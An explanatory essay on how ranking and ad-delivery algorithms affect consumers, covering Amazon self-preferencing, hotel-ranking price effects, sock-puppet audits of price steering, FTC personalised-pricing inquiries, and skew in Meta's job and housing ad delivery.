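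These adjustments only work for features that researchers can observe. Waldfogel (2024) warns that a platform's own products may differ from others in important ways that the data don't record, so an advantage that remains after adjustment may not be convincing evidence of bias. Farronato and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own study. They had no data on how often people click on or buy each product, which Amazon could have used to justify ranking its own products higher. They also say that their findings don't necessarily mean that Amazon's ranking hurts consumers.

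*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) studied the effect on shoppers by using the extension to change what they saw. The researchers randomly assigned American adults to three groups. For one group, the extension removed Amazon's brands from the site. For another, it removed random products, to check that any effect did not come merely from having fewer choices. The third group saw the normal site. Participants shopped for items in set categories, with rewards that gave them a reason to choose carefully, and the extension then tracked their ordinary browsing for eight weeks.

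People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery times but far fewer reviews. They didn't search harder or spend more time on other shopping sites.

The researchers' model of demand suggests that Amazon's brands still matter to shoppers. Removing the brands would cut consumer surplus by an estimated 5.5% in the categories studied, with about a tenth of the loss coming from other sellers raising their prices. The loss varied a good deal between products and was largest for goods such as batteries and bin bags.

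That estimate concerns whether Amazon should sell these products at all. A simulation more relevant to ranking kept them on sale but moved them down to the positions that their visible features or average appeal would justify. Consumer surplus fell slightly, because a substantial group of shoppers prefer Amazon's brands and gain more in total from the high positions than everyone else loses. Participants in a survey had valued an Amazon product at $1.75 less, on average, than a comparable $25 product from another brand, but their tastes varied widely.

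This is good evidence that a platform can favour its own products without hurting its customers, at least in the short run. It is little help in judging the longer-run worry that rival manufacturers will give up, because the model leaves out new products and changes in quality. The participants were also frequent Amazon customers who shopped on computers, and they may like Amazon's brands more than most people do. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research, according to the paper's disclosure.

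### When sellers change their prices

Greminger's simulations hold prices fixed. Real hotels can change their prices whenever they like, and a new ranking rule may give them a reason to. A hotel that maximises profit will charge

*p* = *c* × ε / (ε − 1)

where *c* is the cost of providing one more room and ε is the percentage of its bookings that the hotel loses when it raises its price by 1%. Some of the lost bookings come from guests who see the higher price and go elsewhere. Others disappear because the ranker moves the hotel down the list. The ranker can therefore influence prices without setting any.

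Suppose a room costs a hotel $80 to provide and ε is 5, so the hotel charges $100. The site then introduces a ranking that matches guests to hotels more closely, and each guest gets a room worth $5 more to them. Because the hotels suit them better, guests are less inclined to leave over a price rise, so ε falls to 4 and the hotel raises its price to $106.67. If the market is held fixed, each guest gains $5 from the new ranking. If hotels can adjust their prices, each guest loses $1.67 overall.

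Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, finds the same reversal in a model built on Expedia's data. Kaye trained four rankings that used progressively more information about the traveller, from none to the prices and star ratings of past bookings. He simulated introducing each ranking, then let hotels reset their prices, then let travellers revise their expectations of the list. With prices fixed, personalised rankings raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion at Expedia's scale in 2013. Once hotels had adjusted their prices, the most personalised ranking lowered it by 5% of revenue, or about $2 billion.

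Hotels' profits rose by 4.9%, but travellers lost nearly twice as much as the hotels gained. Hotels sold 4.5% fewer rooms at higher prices, so the total value of bookings stayed about the same. A site that earns a percentage of that total would have seen little sign of a problem in its accounts.

Ranking can also push prices down. Eisfeld (2023) collected hotel listings from Expedia and found that the site tends to show a hotel lower on the page when its price is higher. A hotel that raises its price therefore loses visibility as well as price-conscious guests. Eisfeld estimates that this makes prices €1.89 lower, on average, than they would be if Expedia listed hotels in random order.

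The two results are compatible. Eisfeld compares Expedia's ordinary ranking with a random one, while Kaye asks what would happen if personalised rankings replaced the ordinary one. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the ranking makes raising prices more or less costly for hotels. However, neither economist observed hotels responding to a new ranking rule. Kaye assumes that hotels understand how their prices affect their rank and maximise expected profit, which is a strong assumption for a family guesthouse. If many real hotels adjust slowly or not at all, the true effect lies between Kaye's two figures and could be positive or negative.

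Simply sorting hotels by travellers' surplus also may not serve travellers best when hotels can change their prices in response to the ranking. Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) show mathematically that the best recommendation algorithm for buyers, when sellers can respond to it, biases its recommendations to push prices down. An α above 1 has a similar effect, as in the earlier example where it gave Old Town a reason to cut its price. An auditor who checked one guest's list would see a worse hotel ranked first and record a mistake, even if the rule saved money for guests as a whole.

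Sellers' price adjustments also affect the comparison between revenue and welfare. Greminger's consumer-based ranking lowered the average price of a booking by steering people to cheaper hotels, and the revenue-based ranking did not. If hotels could change their prices in response, they would probably have more reason to cut them under the consumer-based ranking, so the gap between the two rankings may be wider than in the fixed-price estimates. But Kaye points out that a site that accounts for sellers' responses can sometimes earn more by steering people to cheaper products, which would narrow the gap.

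Sites rarely measure any of this. They usually test a new ranking by showing it to a random share of users for a few weeks and comparing their bookings with everyone else's. Hotels typically charge both groups the same price and have little time to react, so the test measures the ranking's effect without hotels' response to it. A regulator who asks a booking site for evidence that its new ranking helps travellers will probably receive a figure like Kaye's 2.3%.

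## Price steering: what audits with simulated shoppers found

Price steering means showing different users different products, or the same products in a different order, so that some users see more expensive ones first. For example, a booking site can put expensive hotels first only for the travellers who seem likely to book them. Price discrimination means charging different users different prices for the same product. A site can do either without the other, and only steering works purely through presentation.

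In June 2012, Mattioli's Wall Street Journal article *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* reported that the travel site Orbitz had found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, and had started showing them different and sometimes costlier options. CBS News' *Orbitz steers Mac users to pricier hotels* put the gap at $20 to $30 a night on an average booking of around $100. Orbitz's executives replied that Mac users paid the same as anyone else for the same room and could always sort the list by price.

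Justia Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012) describes the newspaper's test searches. Macs and PCs got the same hotels in several major cities, but in others, such as Miami Beach, Mac users saw pricier boutique hotels on the first page. Overall, hotels on the first page of the Mac search cost about 11% more than those on the first page of the PC search. The first page matters so much to Orbitz because, according to figures quoted in the article, half of its customers booked one of the top five hotels and a quarter booked the first.

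### How an audit with simulated users works

Two people who run the same search can get different lists for ordinary reasons. A hotel may sell its last room between the two searches, or the site's data centres may hold slightly different versions of the list. The site may also be testing a new ranking on a random share of its visitors.

A sock-puppet audit is designed to rule these out. Researchers run simulated users that differ in one trait and compare what each one sees. In 2014, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, did it as follows:

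1. They set up automated browsers with identical settings, all connecting from Boston.
2. They changed one trait. In one test, for instance, each browser reported a different operating system.
3. They added a twin, an exact copy of one of the simulated users.
4. They sent the same search from every browser at the same moment and to the same server, and repeated this with 20 searches a day on each site.
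5. They compared the lists. Differences between the twins can only be noise. If users with different traits differ more than the twins do, the trait explains the excess.

If 10% of the hotels shown to the twins differ, but 25% differ between a Mac user and a Windows user, the operating system accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of the difference. The auditor still can't tell which hotels moved because of it.

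Hannak and colleagues compare lists with three measures. The first, the Jaccard index, measures overlap. It is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Two pages of 25 hotels each, with 23 in common, score 23/27, or 0.85. The second, Kendall's τ, measures order. It is the share of product pairs that are in the same order on both lists minus the share that are in the opposite order, so a score of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the same order.

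The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, shows how close a list comes to putting the most expensive products first. For prices *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on down the page, the researchers calculate

*p*₁ + *p*₂/log₂2 + *p*₃/log₂3 + …

They divide the result by the highest total possible, found by pooling the products that the compared users saw and sorting them from most expensive to cheapest. Three hotels at $200, $150 and $100 score 1 in that order and 0.91 in reverse, so a small change in the score can reflect a large change in the list. The formula also gives first and second place equal weight, because log₂2 equals 1, so a site could swap its top two hotels without affecting the score. On a site where a quarter of customers book the first hotel, that swap could matter a lot.

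### The rich shopper and the thrifty one

In an early audit in July 2012, weeks after the Orbitz story, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues spent a week giving two simulated shoppers different browsing histories (*Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet*, 2012). One visited luxury-goods sites, and the other visited discount and price-comparison sites. Both allowed advertising companies to track them.

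The two shoppers saw different products, though never different prices for the same product. When they searched Google for headphones, the products it suggested to the affluent shopper cost four times as much on average. On the travel site Cheaptickets, the top ten hotels shown to the affluent shopper cost an average of 15% more across eight European cities.

Those are large gaps, but the audit did not compare identical simulated shoppers to measure how much two lists would differ by chance. Hannak and colleagues later found that Cheaptickets varied the order of its hotels at random. The audit averaged its results over eight cities and eight dates, which should have removed much of that noise. The headphones result is less certain, since each shopper typically saw only about a dozen products in a category and a few luxury headphones could have raised the average.

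Mikians and colleagues also checked 600 products with eight combinations of browser and operating system, and found no price differences. This doesn't contradict the Orbitz story, which was about the order of results. The researchers compared order only on Google and Bing.

The researchers did find price differences linked to the referring site and the shopper's location. Shoplet, an office-supplies shop, charged an average of 23% less when a shopper arrived from a particular price-comparison site. Prices at Staples varied by up to 11% within Massachusetts. The researchers did not call the location differences price discrimination, because local competition or delivery costs could explain them.

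### Sixteen sites and 300 real people

Hannak and colleagues tested ten large retailers and six travel sites in spring 2014. They began with 300 real people, who searched in their own browsers with their accumulated cookies. For every search, the researchers' system simultaneously sent the same search from two blank browsers. The researchers measured noise by the difference between the two blank browsers' results.

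Real users saw noticeably reordered results on Newegg, Sears, Walmart and Priceline. The new order followed price only at Sears, where they saw cheaper products nearer the top. The real-user test therefore produced no clear case of a site putting more expensive products first. The test couldn't show whether Expedia and Hotels.com did so, because even the two blank browsers rarely got matching results on those sites.

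On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites had more. Real users on average saw higher prices than the blank browsers showed. One person saw a price of $633 for a hotel that was $565 in the blank browsers, and some other gaps were hundreds of dollars.

The researchers then looked for the cause of such differences by testing simulated users who varied in browser, operating system, login status, click history and purchase history. To create the purchase histories, they reserved real hotel rooms every night for a week, at an average of $329 for one simulated user and $108 for another, then cancelled them all. The table lists the sites that treated these users differently.

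| Site | What made the difference | Order of products | Price of the same product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | Small changes, unrelated to price | About 5% of hotels differed, averaging $12 cheaper for members |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random test groups | Dearer hotels nearer the top for some groups | No difference found |
| Priceline | Clicking on or booking cheap rooms | Large changes, unrelated to price | No difference found |
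| Travelocity | Using an iPhone or iPad | Large changes, unrelated to price | About 5% of hotels differed, by about $15 in the user's favour |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | Dearer products nearer the top | About 6% of products differed on Android, by about 41 cents |

Best Buy, CDW, JCPenney, Macy's, Office Depot and Staples showed no steering or price discrimination with either real or simulated users. None of the simulated traits affected rental car results. Orbitz no longer treated Mac users differently, because it had dropped that ranking after a month.

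The controlled tests found price steering on three sites, and it didn't depend on how much the user had spent before on any of them. Hannak and colleagues accept that Home Depot's different results may have been a by-product of serving different versions of its website to phones and computers, rather than a pricing strategy.

### Expedia's random groups

On Expedia, Hannak and colleagues found that the twins' results never matched each other, but each twin's results consistently matched those of other simulated users that it had nothing in common with. They suspected that Expedia was using the cookie in each visitor's browser to assign visitors to random groups, and showing each group a different ranking.

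They checked this with a simulated user that deleted its cookies after every search. As they had predicted, it kept changing groups, with 62% of its results matching one group, 21% a second and 9% a third. Hotels at the top of the page were more expensive in the two larger groups. Expedia's executives confirmed that the company ran extensive tests of this kind, according to Northeastern University's page about the project.

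The paper describes this as steering some users towards more expensive hotels. But by those shares, more than four fifths of searches got a ranking that favoured more expensive hotels, so Expedia could equally be described as steering a small group towards cheaper ones. An outside audit can't settle which description is right, because that depends on which ranking counts as normal.

The Expedia case also shows how an audit without twins could go badly wrong. At those shares, two identical visitors would land in different groups about half the time. The groups in the audit lasted for weeks before Expedia reshuffled them, so someone comparing one Mac with one PC could see a steady difference and wrongly attribute it to the Mac.

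A traveller sees the same results whether Expedia selected that person at random or by a targeting rule, but the selection method matters more to a regulator. A random test spreads any harm across all kinds of people and may end in a month, while a rule that targets new parents or people in a hurry concentrates the harm on those groups.

### Beyond the first page of results

The audits recorded only the lists shown to simulated users, so they can't be used to tell whether real shoppers bought the more expensive items. Some people probably would, since hotels near the top of Expedia's lists got more bookings even when the order was random. But estimating the loss per shopper from an audit's price gap would require purchase data, which the sites hold.

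Hannak and colleagues say that their method can identify personalisation but can't establish its absence, because a site may use a trait that nobody tested. For example, real users got reordered results at Newegg, Sears and Walmart, but none of the simulated traits could reproduce them. Something in those users' real histories presumably affected the order, but the researchers couldn't identify it from the users' cookies, which are mostly random strings of characters.

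Even when auditors test the right trait, the site may not recognise it. A week of visits to jewellery shops is meant to suggest wealth, but a retailer might infer that the shopper is getting engaged, or infer nothing at all. Karan, Balepur and Sundaram's *Your Browsing History May Cost You* (2023) avoids this problem by making no claim about who its simulated users are. It assumes only that sellers can tell that the users visited different websites.

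One audit ran nine simulated users on the travel site Kayak, eight with browsing histories and one without, and compared the prices that the same seller offered them for the same flight or room. Prices differed in only about 4.5% of the flight comparisons and 1.8% of the hotel comparisons, but 25 of the 34 flight sellers and 134 of the 427 hotel sellers sometimes offered different users different prices. The worst-treated user could expect to lose up to $6 on a flight, compared with 44 cents by chance, and up to $3 on a hotel, compared with 9 cents by chance. Flights and rooms each cost about $270 on average.

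Two of the browsing histories came from earlier studies, which had designed them to resemble those of older people. At one flight seller, a simulated user with the first history had an estimated chance of about 96% of getting a higher price than the user with no history. For the second history, the chance was 39% to 49%. An auditor who had used only the first might have reported that the seller discriminated against older people.

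This audit is newer and much larger than the 2014 audit, but it compared only prices, so it couldn't detect whether Kayak showed the nine users results in different orders. It also can't detect discounts sent through other channels. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) points out that a seller can advertise a single price on its website and email each customer a different coupon.

### The American inquiries

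Regulators have shown more interest in personalised prices than in personalised rankings. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain the pricing tools and services they offered to other businesses. The FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings the following January, in *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*. Ranking tools were "not the intended focus", but some of the companies mentioned them.

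According to the staff, these tools can reorder a shopper's search results using the shopper's profile, their behaviour on the site, or how profitable each product is. In one hypothetical example, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of their results. This would be a clear case of price steering, but the staff did not report finding any shop that did it. The companies had at least 250 clients between them, but that figure covers every kind of tool in the study, so it doesn't measure how many shops personalise their rankings.

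Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the early release, arguing that the staff should finish the work and issue a final report. He later became chair and closed the study. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study.

The replacement collects information directly from sellers. In a press release of 28 October 2026, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry*, the FTC (2026) announced orders to nine companies: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-sharing firms Uber and Lyft, the delivery firms DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. Within 45 days of receiving the orders, the companies must describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, where they use gig workers,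 pay. Most answers should therefore arrive around mid-December. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the orders are not accusations and that the FTC has announced no findings against any of the nine.

These orders concern what people pay and earn, not how products are ranked. The policy that the FTC proposed in August 2026 also concerns prices rather than ranking. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), it would target businesses that use consumer data to set individual prices without adequate disclosure. A shop that charged everyone the same prices but moved more expensive products up the page for people who seemed likely to pay would not be setting individual prices. The new-parent example from 2025 would probably fall outside both the orders and the proposed policy.

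In a recent study of grocery prices, Consumer Reports and two campaign groups had volunteers fill identical Instacart baskets at the same time. James reports that the analysis covered 193 people and that about three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with some prices differing by as much as 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. Instacart said it had assigned customers to the tests at random and did not use personal data to set prices. The study found no proof to the contrary, which leaves much the same puzzle as Expedia's groups did in 2014. According to Consumer Reports, Instacart has since stopped offering the technology behind such tests at Target and Costco.

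One finding from the Instacart tests does concern presentation. heise online's *AI-Powered Price Optimization* reports that some shoppers paid the same price for the same item but saw different "was" prices next to it, which made the discount look larger to some than to others. Comparing only the prices paid would not have revealed this difference. Personalised display is also spreading beyond lists. Money.ca describes a study in which AI shopping agents showed different sponsored products once they knew or had guessed a user's socio-economic status.

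### When a dearer first page suits the user

Orbitz could reasonably say that it was showing Mac users hotels they liked. Suppose the hotels on the first page average $100 a night for a PC user and $111 for a Mac user. The Mac user benefits if the more expensive hotels are worth more than $11 extra to them. Mac users had already been choosing to spend $20 to $30 more. An audit can measure the $11 difference, but not what a hotel is worth to a simulated user.

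Many of the differences that Hannak and colleagues found favoured the people they affected. Cheaptickets offered lower prices to its members, Travelocity offered lower prices to iPhone users, and Sears showed real users cheaper products first. Orbitz objected to a draft that called price discrimination "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the description.

Better evidence comes from a large online retailer that showed personalised rankings to randomly chosen customers and a best-seller list to others. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) reports that the personalised rankings led people to search more and buy more. The researchers also worked out that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but they estimate that customers still gained.

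This is strong evidence against the view that personalised rankings are harmful in themselves. It is a weaker defence of the profit weighting, because customers might have gained even more without it. The evidence also comes from a single retailer. Sellers may respond to personalised rankings by raising their prices, as they did in Kaye's model of Expedia. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar risk in simulations where software set the sellers' prices. When a ranking already matches products to each shopper, cutting a price does less to move a product up the list.

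Average gains can also hide who loses. A student with a second-hand Mac gets the same first page as a consultant with a new one, and has to scroll or re-sort to find the hotels that a PC user sees straight away. Personalised prices can likewise leave some people better off and others worse off. Dubé and Misra (2017) studied such prices at a large digital firm in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. According to Karan and colleagues' summary, consumers lost as a group, although most individuals were better off.

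A site may not detect that it has misjudged someone like the student, since some Mac users will book the more expensive hotels simply because they are listed first.

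## Ad delivery: how neutral targeting produces unequal audiences

On Facebook, an advertiser pays for a post and says who may see it, and the platform then picks which of those people do. The others can't find the ad by scrolling, the way a traveller can scroll past a hotel they dislike to see more options. A woman who never sees an ad for an electrician's job has no way of knowing that there was one, so she hasn't turned the job down.

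Delivery skew is the difference in make-up between the audience an advertiser targets and the audience that sees the ad. For example, an employer can target every adult in a city, half of them women, and reach mostly men.

### One auction for each ad slot

Whenever Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a chance to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

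total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its pictures and text. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, so they don't see the bid, the estimated action rate or the quality score.

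Suppose an employer bids $4 a click for an ad with a quality score of 0.01. Meta predicts a 2% chance that each man will click and a 1% chance that each woman will. The ad's total value is then 0.09 for a man (4 × 0.02 + 0.01) and 0.05 for a woman (4 × 0.01 + 0.01). Whether it wins each auction depends on the best rival ad. The table assumes equal numbers of men and women and a budget that never runs out.

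| Predicted clicks | Best rival's total value | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for men, 1% for women | Anywhere from 0 to 0.10 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 2% for men, 1% for women | Always 0.07 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% for both | 0 to 0.10 for men, 0 to 0.18 for women | 90% | 50% | 64% |

An auction has one winner, so a twofold difference in predicted clicks can leave women out entirely, as in the middle row. In the bottom row, Meta expects women to click as often as men, but other advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so the audience is again 64% male. A small budget can make this worse, because software designed to get the most clicks for $20 will buy the cheapest ones first.

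*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists several main causes of skew, including predicted relevance, competition, and real differences in how often groups respond to an ad. If men actually click on an ad twice as often as women, even a perfect predictor of clicks will favour them.

### From simulated users to real ads

The best-known early audit of job ads, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015), used the sock-puppet method. Its tool, AdFisher, ran simulated users who were identical except for the gender entered in Google's ad settings. They visited job sites and then recorded the ads that Google showed them on a news site. Google showed an ad for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the simulated men 1,852 times and to the simulated women 318 times.

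AdFisher could not identify the cause of this striking gap. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men. Other advertisers might have outbid it for ad space shown to women, or Google's software might have predicted that men would click more often. An auditor who sees only the finished page can't tell which of these happened.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied ad delivery from the advertiser's side, so they knew how the ad was targeted. The Facebook ad promoted careers in science and engineering, ran in 191 countries, and was open to both sexes. About 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that young women cost more to reach because advertisers value them as customers, so a system that tries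 to get the most views for the budget shows the ad to more men.

A single ad's audience still leaves some doubt about whether the platform caused the imbalance, since men and women may spend different amounts of time on Facebook. Researchers therefore turned to the paired-ad test, in which they buy two real ads that differ in one respect and compare the audiences. Both ads run at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so if fewer women are online that day, or ads cost more to show to them, both ads are affected. A remaining difference between the audiences suggests that the platform treated the ads differently because of their content.

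Real ads have other advantages over simulated users. The auditor sets the targeting, so nobody can blame a skewed audience on hidden instructions from the advertiser. The people who see the ads have years of real behaviour behind them, so the auditor doesn't have to guess at a realistic browsing history. The platform also reports how many men and women saw each ad.

The platform doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so auditors infer it from location. They use public voter records that include race to pick Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, then upload the list as the ad's audience. They can then estimate the audience's racial makeup from the platform's breakdown by area.

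However, the paired test misses most of the effect that Lambrecht and Tucker described, because advertisers pay more to reach women with both ads in a pair. Two job ads could each reach an audience that is 64% male, and the test would show no difference between them.

### What the paired tests found

For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran the first of these tests on Facebook, using the same target audience for ads for three kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs one that was 75% Black.

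The researchers also tested how Facebook chose these audiences. They made some of the pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences were skewed much as before. Users' reactions to the pictures can't have caused the skew, which suggests that Facebook's software had classified the images and predicted who would respond.

Lumber and cashier jobs require different experience, and a platform could argue that fewer women have the experience for lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ in gender makeup. One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and Instacart, where most are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to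 an audience with a larger share of men, although anyone qualified for one job was qualified for the other. The same tests found no such skew on LinkedIn.

The LinkedIn result matters for the platforms' defence because it suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without sorting similar jobs by sex. However, these audits used a handful of ads, and failing to detect skew doesn't prove that none exists.

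*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) paired ads from for-profit colleges with ads from public ones. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users. Some of these colleges had a record of predatory marketing, so seeing the ad could be harmful, whereas most of the other audits concern people who miss out on a good opportunity.

Skewed delivery also occurs outside Meta and outside the laboratory. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google search ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted an even split between men and women, partly because women own only 39% of American businesses. In data from April to November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke also cite a Californian food-benefit campaign that consistently reached too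 few Spanish speakers.

*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) concludes that delivery on Facebook and Instagram shapes who sees political ads beyond what the advertisers intended. The study relied on Meta's public ad library, which has little data on audiences and none on prices or predicted engagement, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than a paired test.

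### Relevance or bias

Platforms reply that their systems look for relevance. According to the complaint in a lawsuit over education ads, quoted in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Meta says it matches ads to users by relevance and by value to both user and advertiser. This is a serious argument, because most people would rather see ads that interest them, advertisers don't want to pay to reach uninterested people, and few would object if an ad for bodybuilding products reached mostly men.

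Suppose the earlier employer, whose job ad appeals to 2% of men and 1% of women, has the budget for 10,000 views. Showing the ad only to men would produce 200 clicks. Splitting the views evenly would produce 150, a quarter fewer, but 50 of those would come from women who would otherwise have missed the job.

With an even split, two thirds of the people who click are still men, which reflects their greater interest in the ad. That difference doesn't justify never showing the ad to the women who would respond to it.

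Relevance doesn't explain every case. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women were more interested in the ad than men but saw it less, because other advertisers were paying more to reach them. In the test with delivery drivers, the two jobs required much the same qualifications. Clicks are also a poor measure of relevance to an employer, who wants suitable applicants and not necessarily more clicks.

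Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for other ads. That would at least leave the trade-off to the people the ranking can harm, though few users may bother to change the setting.

### The settlement and the variance formula

American regulators first focused on targeting. After civil-rights groups sued, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to target ads for housing, jobs or credit. It also replaced a tool for finding similar users with a restricted version called Special Ad Audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues later found that the restricted version still produced skewed audiences.

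In the next case, the US Justice Department challenged ad delivery itself. It sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that the company's housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under that law. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System.

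The system tries to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience that could have seen it:

1. Meta finds the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days.
2. It adds up all the ad views, or impressions, that these users received in that time, and calculates each group's share. This is the eligible ratio.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the ad's own impressions. This is the delivery ratio.
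4. A model uses the gap between the two, along with a numerical summary of the next potential viewer, to raise or lower the ad's bid in the auction.

The model doesn't directly receive a viewer's sex or race. For its measurements, Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

The gap is called variance, although it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics:

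variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would close the gap.

The eligible ratio counts impressions, so heavy users count for more than light ones. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but women received 60% of the audience's ad impressions last month. The system will then aim to give women 60% of the new ad's impressions.

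In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance must fall below a threshold.

| Size of ad | Gender variance within 10% | Gender variance within 5% | Race variance within 10% | Race variance within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

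These targets still allow sizable differences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, men can receive 60% of an ad's impressions, 1.5 times as many as women, and the ad still counts as within 10%.

Meta also measures gender and race separately. An ad that went only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, could show no disparity on either measure without a single Black woman seeing it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticises the system for failing to protect people from discrimination based on combinations of such traits.

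An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and sends it aggregate figures for each ad every four months. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from those figures but runs no ads of its own. It once needed more detailed data than it had, so it created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis. This review can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but would have much more trouble catching errors in the figures Meta supplied.

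### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues ran the independent test that the reviewer didn't. They bought each ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off, and compared the results. Meta refuses housing ads that lack a housing label, so they used non-housing ads and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch the system on.

The six ads were for a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. Each ad was tested three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

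Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender tests left less room for improvement, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. This makes the results look tidier than they are, because those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test is strong evidence that the system pulls very different ads towards a similar audience, but weaker evidence that this audience matches the one the settlement requires.

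Despite the improvement, switching the system on reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since on a fixed budget an ad that reaches fewer people costs more per person. Both the advertiser and the people who would otherwise have seen the ad are worse off.

Meta had volunteered to extend the system to jobs and credit. In Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company said it would do so in the United States later that year. To check, the researchers relabelled the hair-product ad:

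| Label on the ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| None, system off | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |

Under the job and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%. The settlement's targets don't apply to job and credit ads, and Meta seems to have held itself to a looser standard for them. But the test used only one ad, for a hair product, and three audiences, which is too little to estimate how well the system works for real job ads.

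The researchers also tried a cruder remedy, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Some loss of reach may be unavoidable when a platform evens out an audience, but Meta's system loses more than necessary.

Advertisers mostly can't use this remedy themselves. For housing, job and finance ads, Meta sets the gender option to "all genders" and generally fixes the age range at 18 to 65 and over, according to its *Ads and Commerce* documentation. The rule exists to stop employers from excluding women, but it also stops them from spending extra to reach women. Meta could split the budget for advertisers, because it already estimates the demographics needed to do so.

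Google let the state agency target by gender, so Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar split there in early 2025. Google doesn't let advertisers target people whose gender it can't infer, so splitting the whole budget between men and women would have excluded them. Corpus and Koenecke designed their split to include these people. The skew fell, and the split cost less than targeting everyone by demographic group.

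### Three gaps in the settlement's terms

The settlement counts impressions, and Imana and colleagues show that this can hide unequal reach. If an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, each sex has received 100 impressions. The ad's variance from an even split is zero, even though it has reached 100 men and only one woman. Counting people instead of impressions would fix this.

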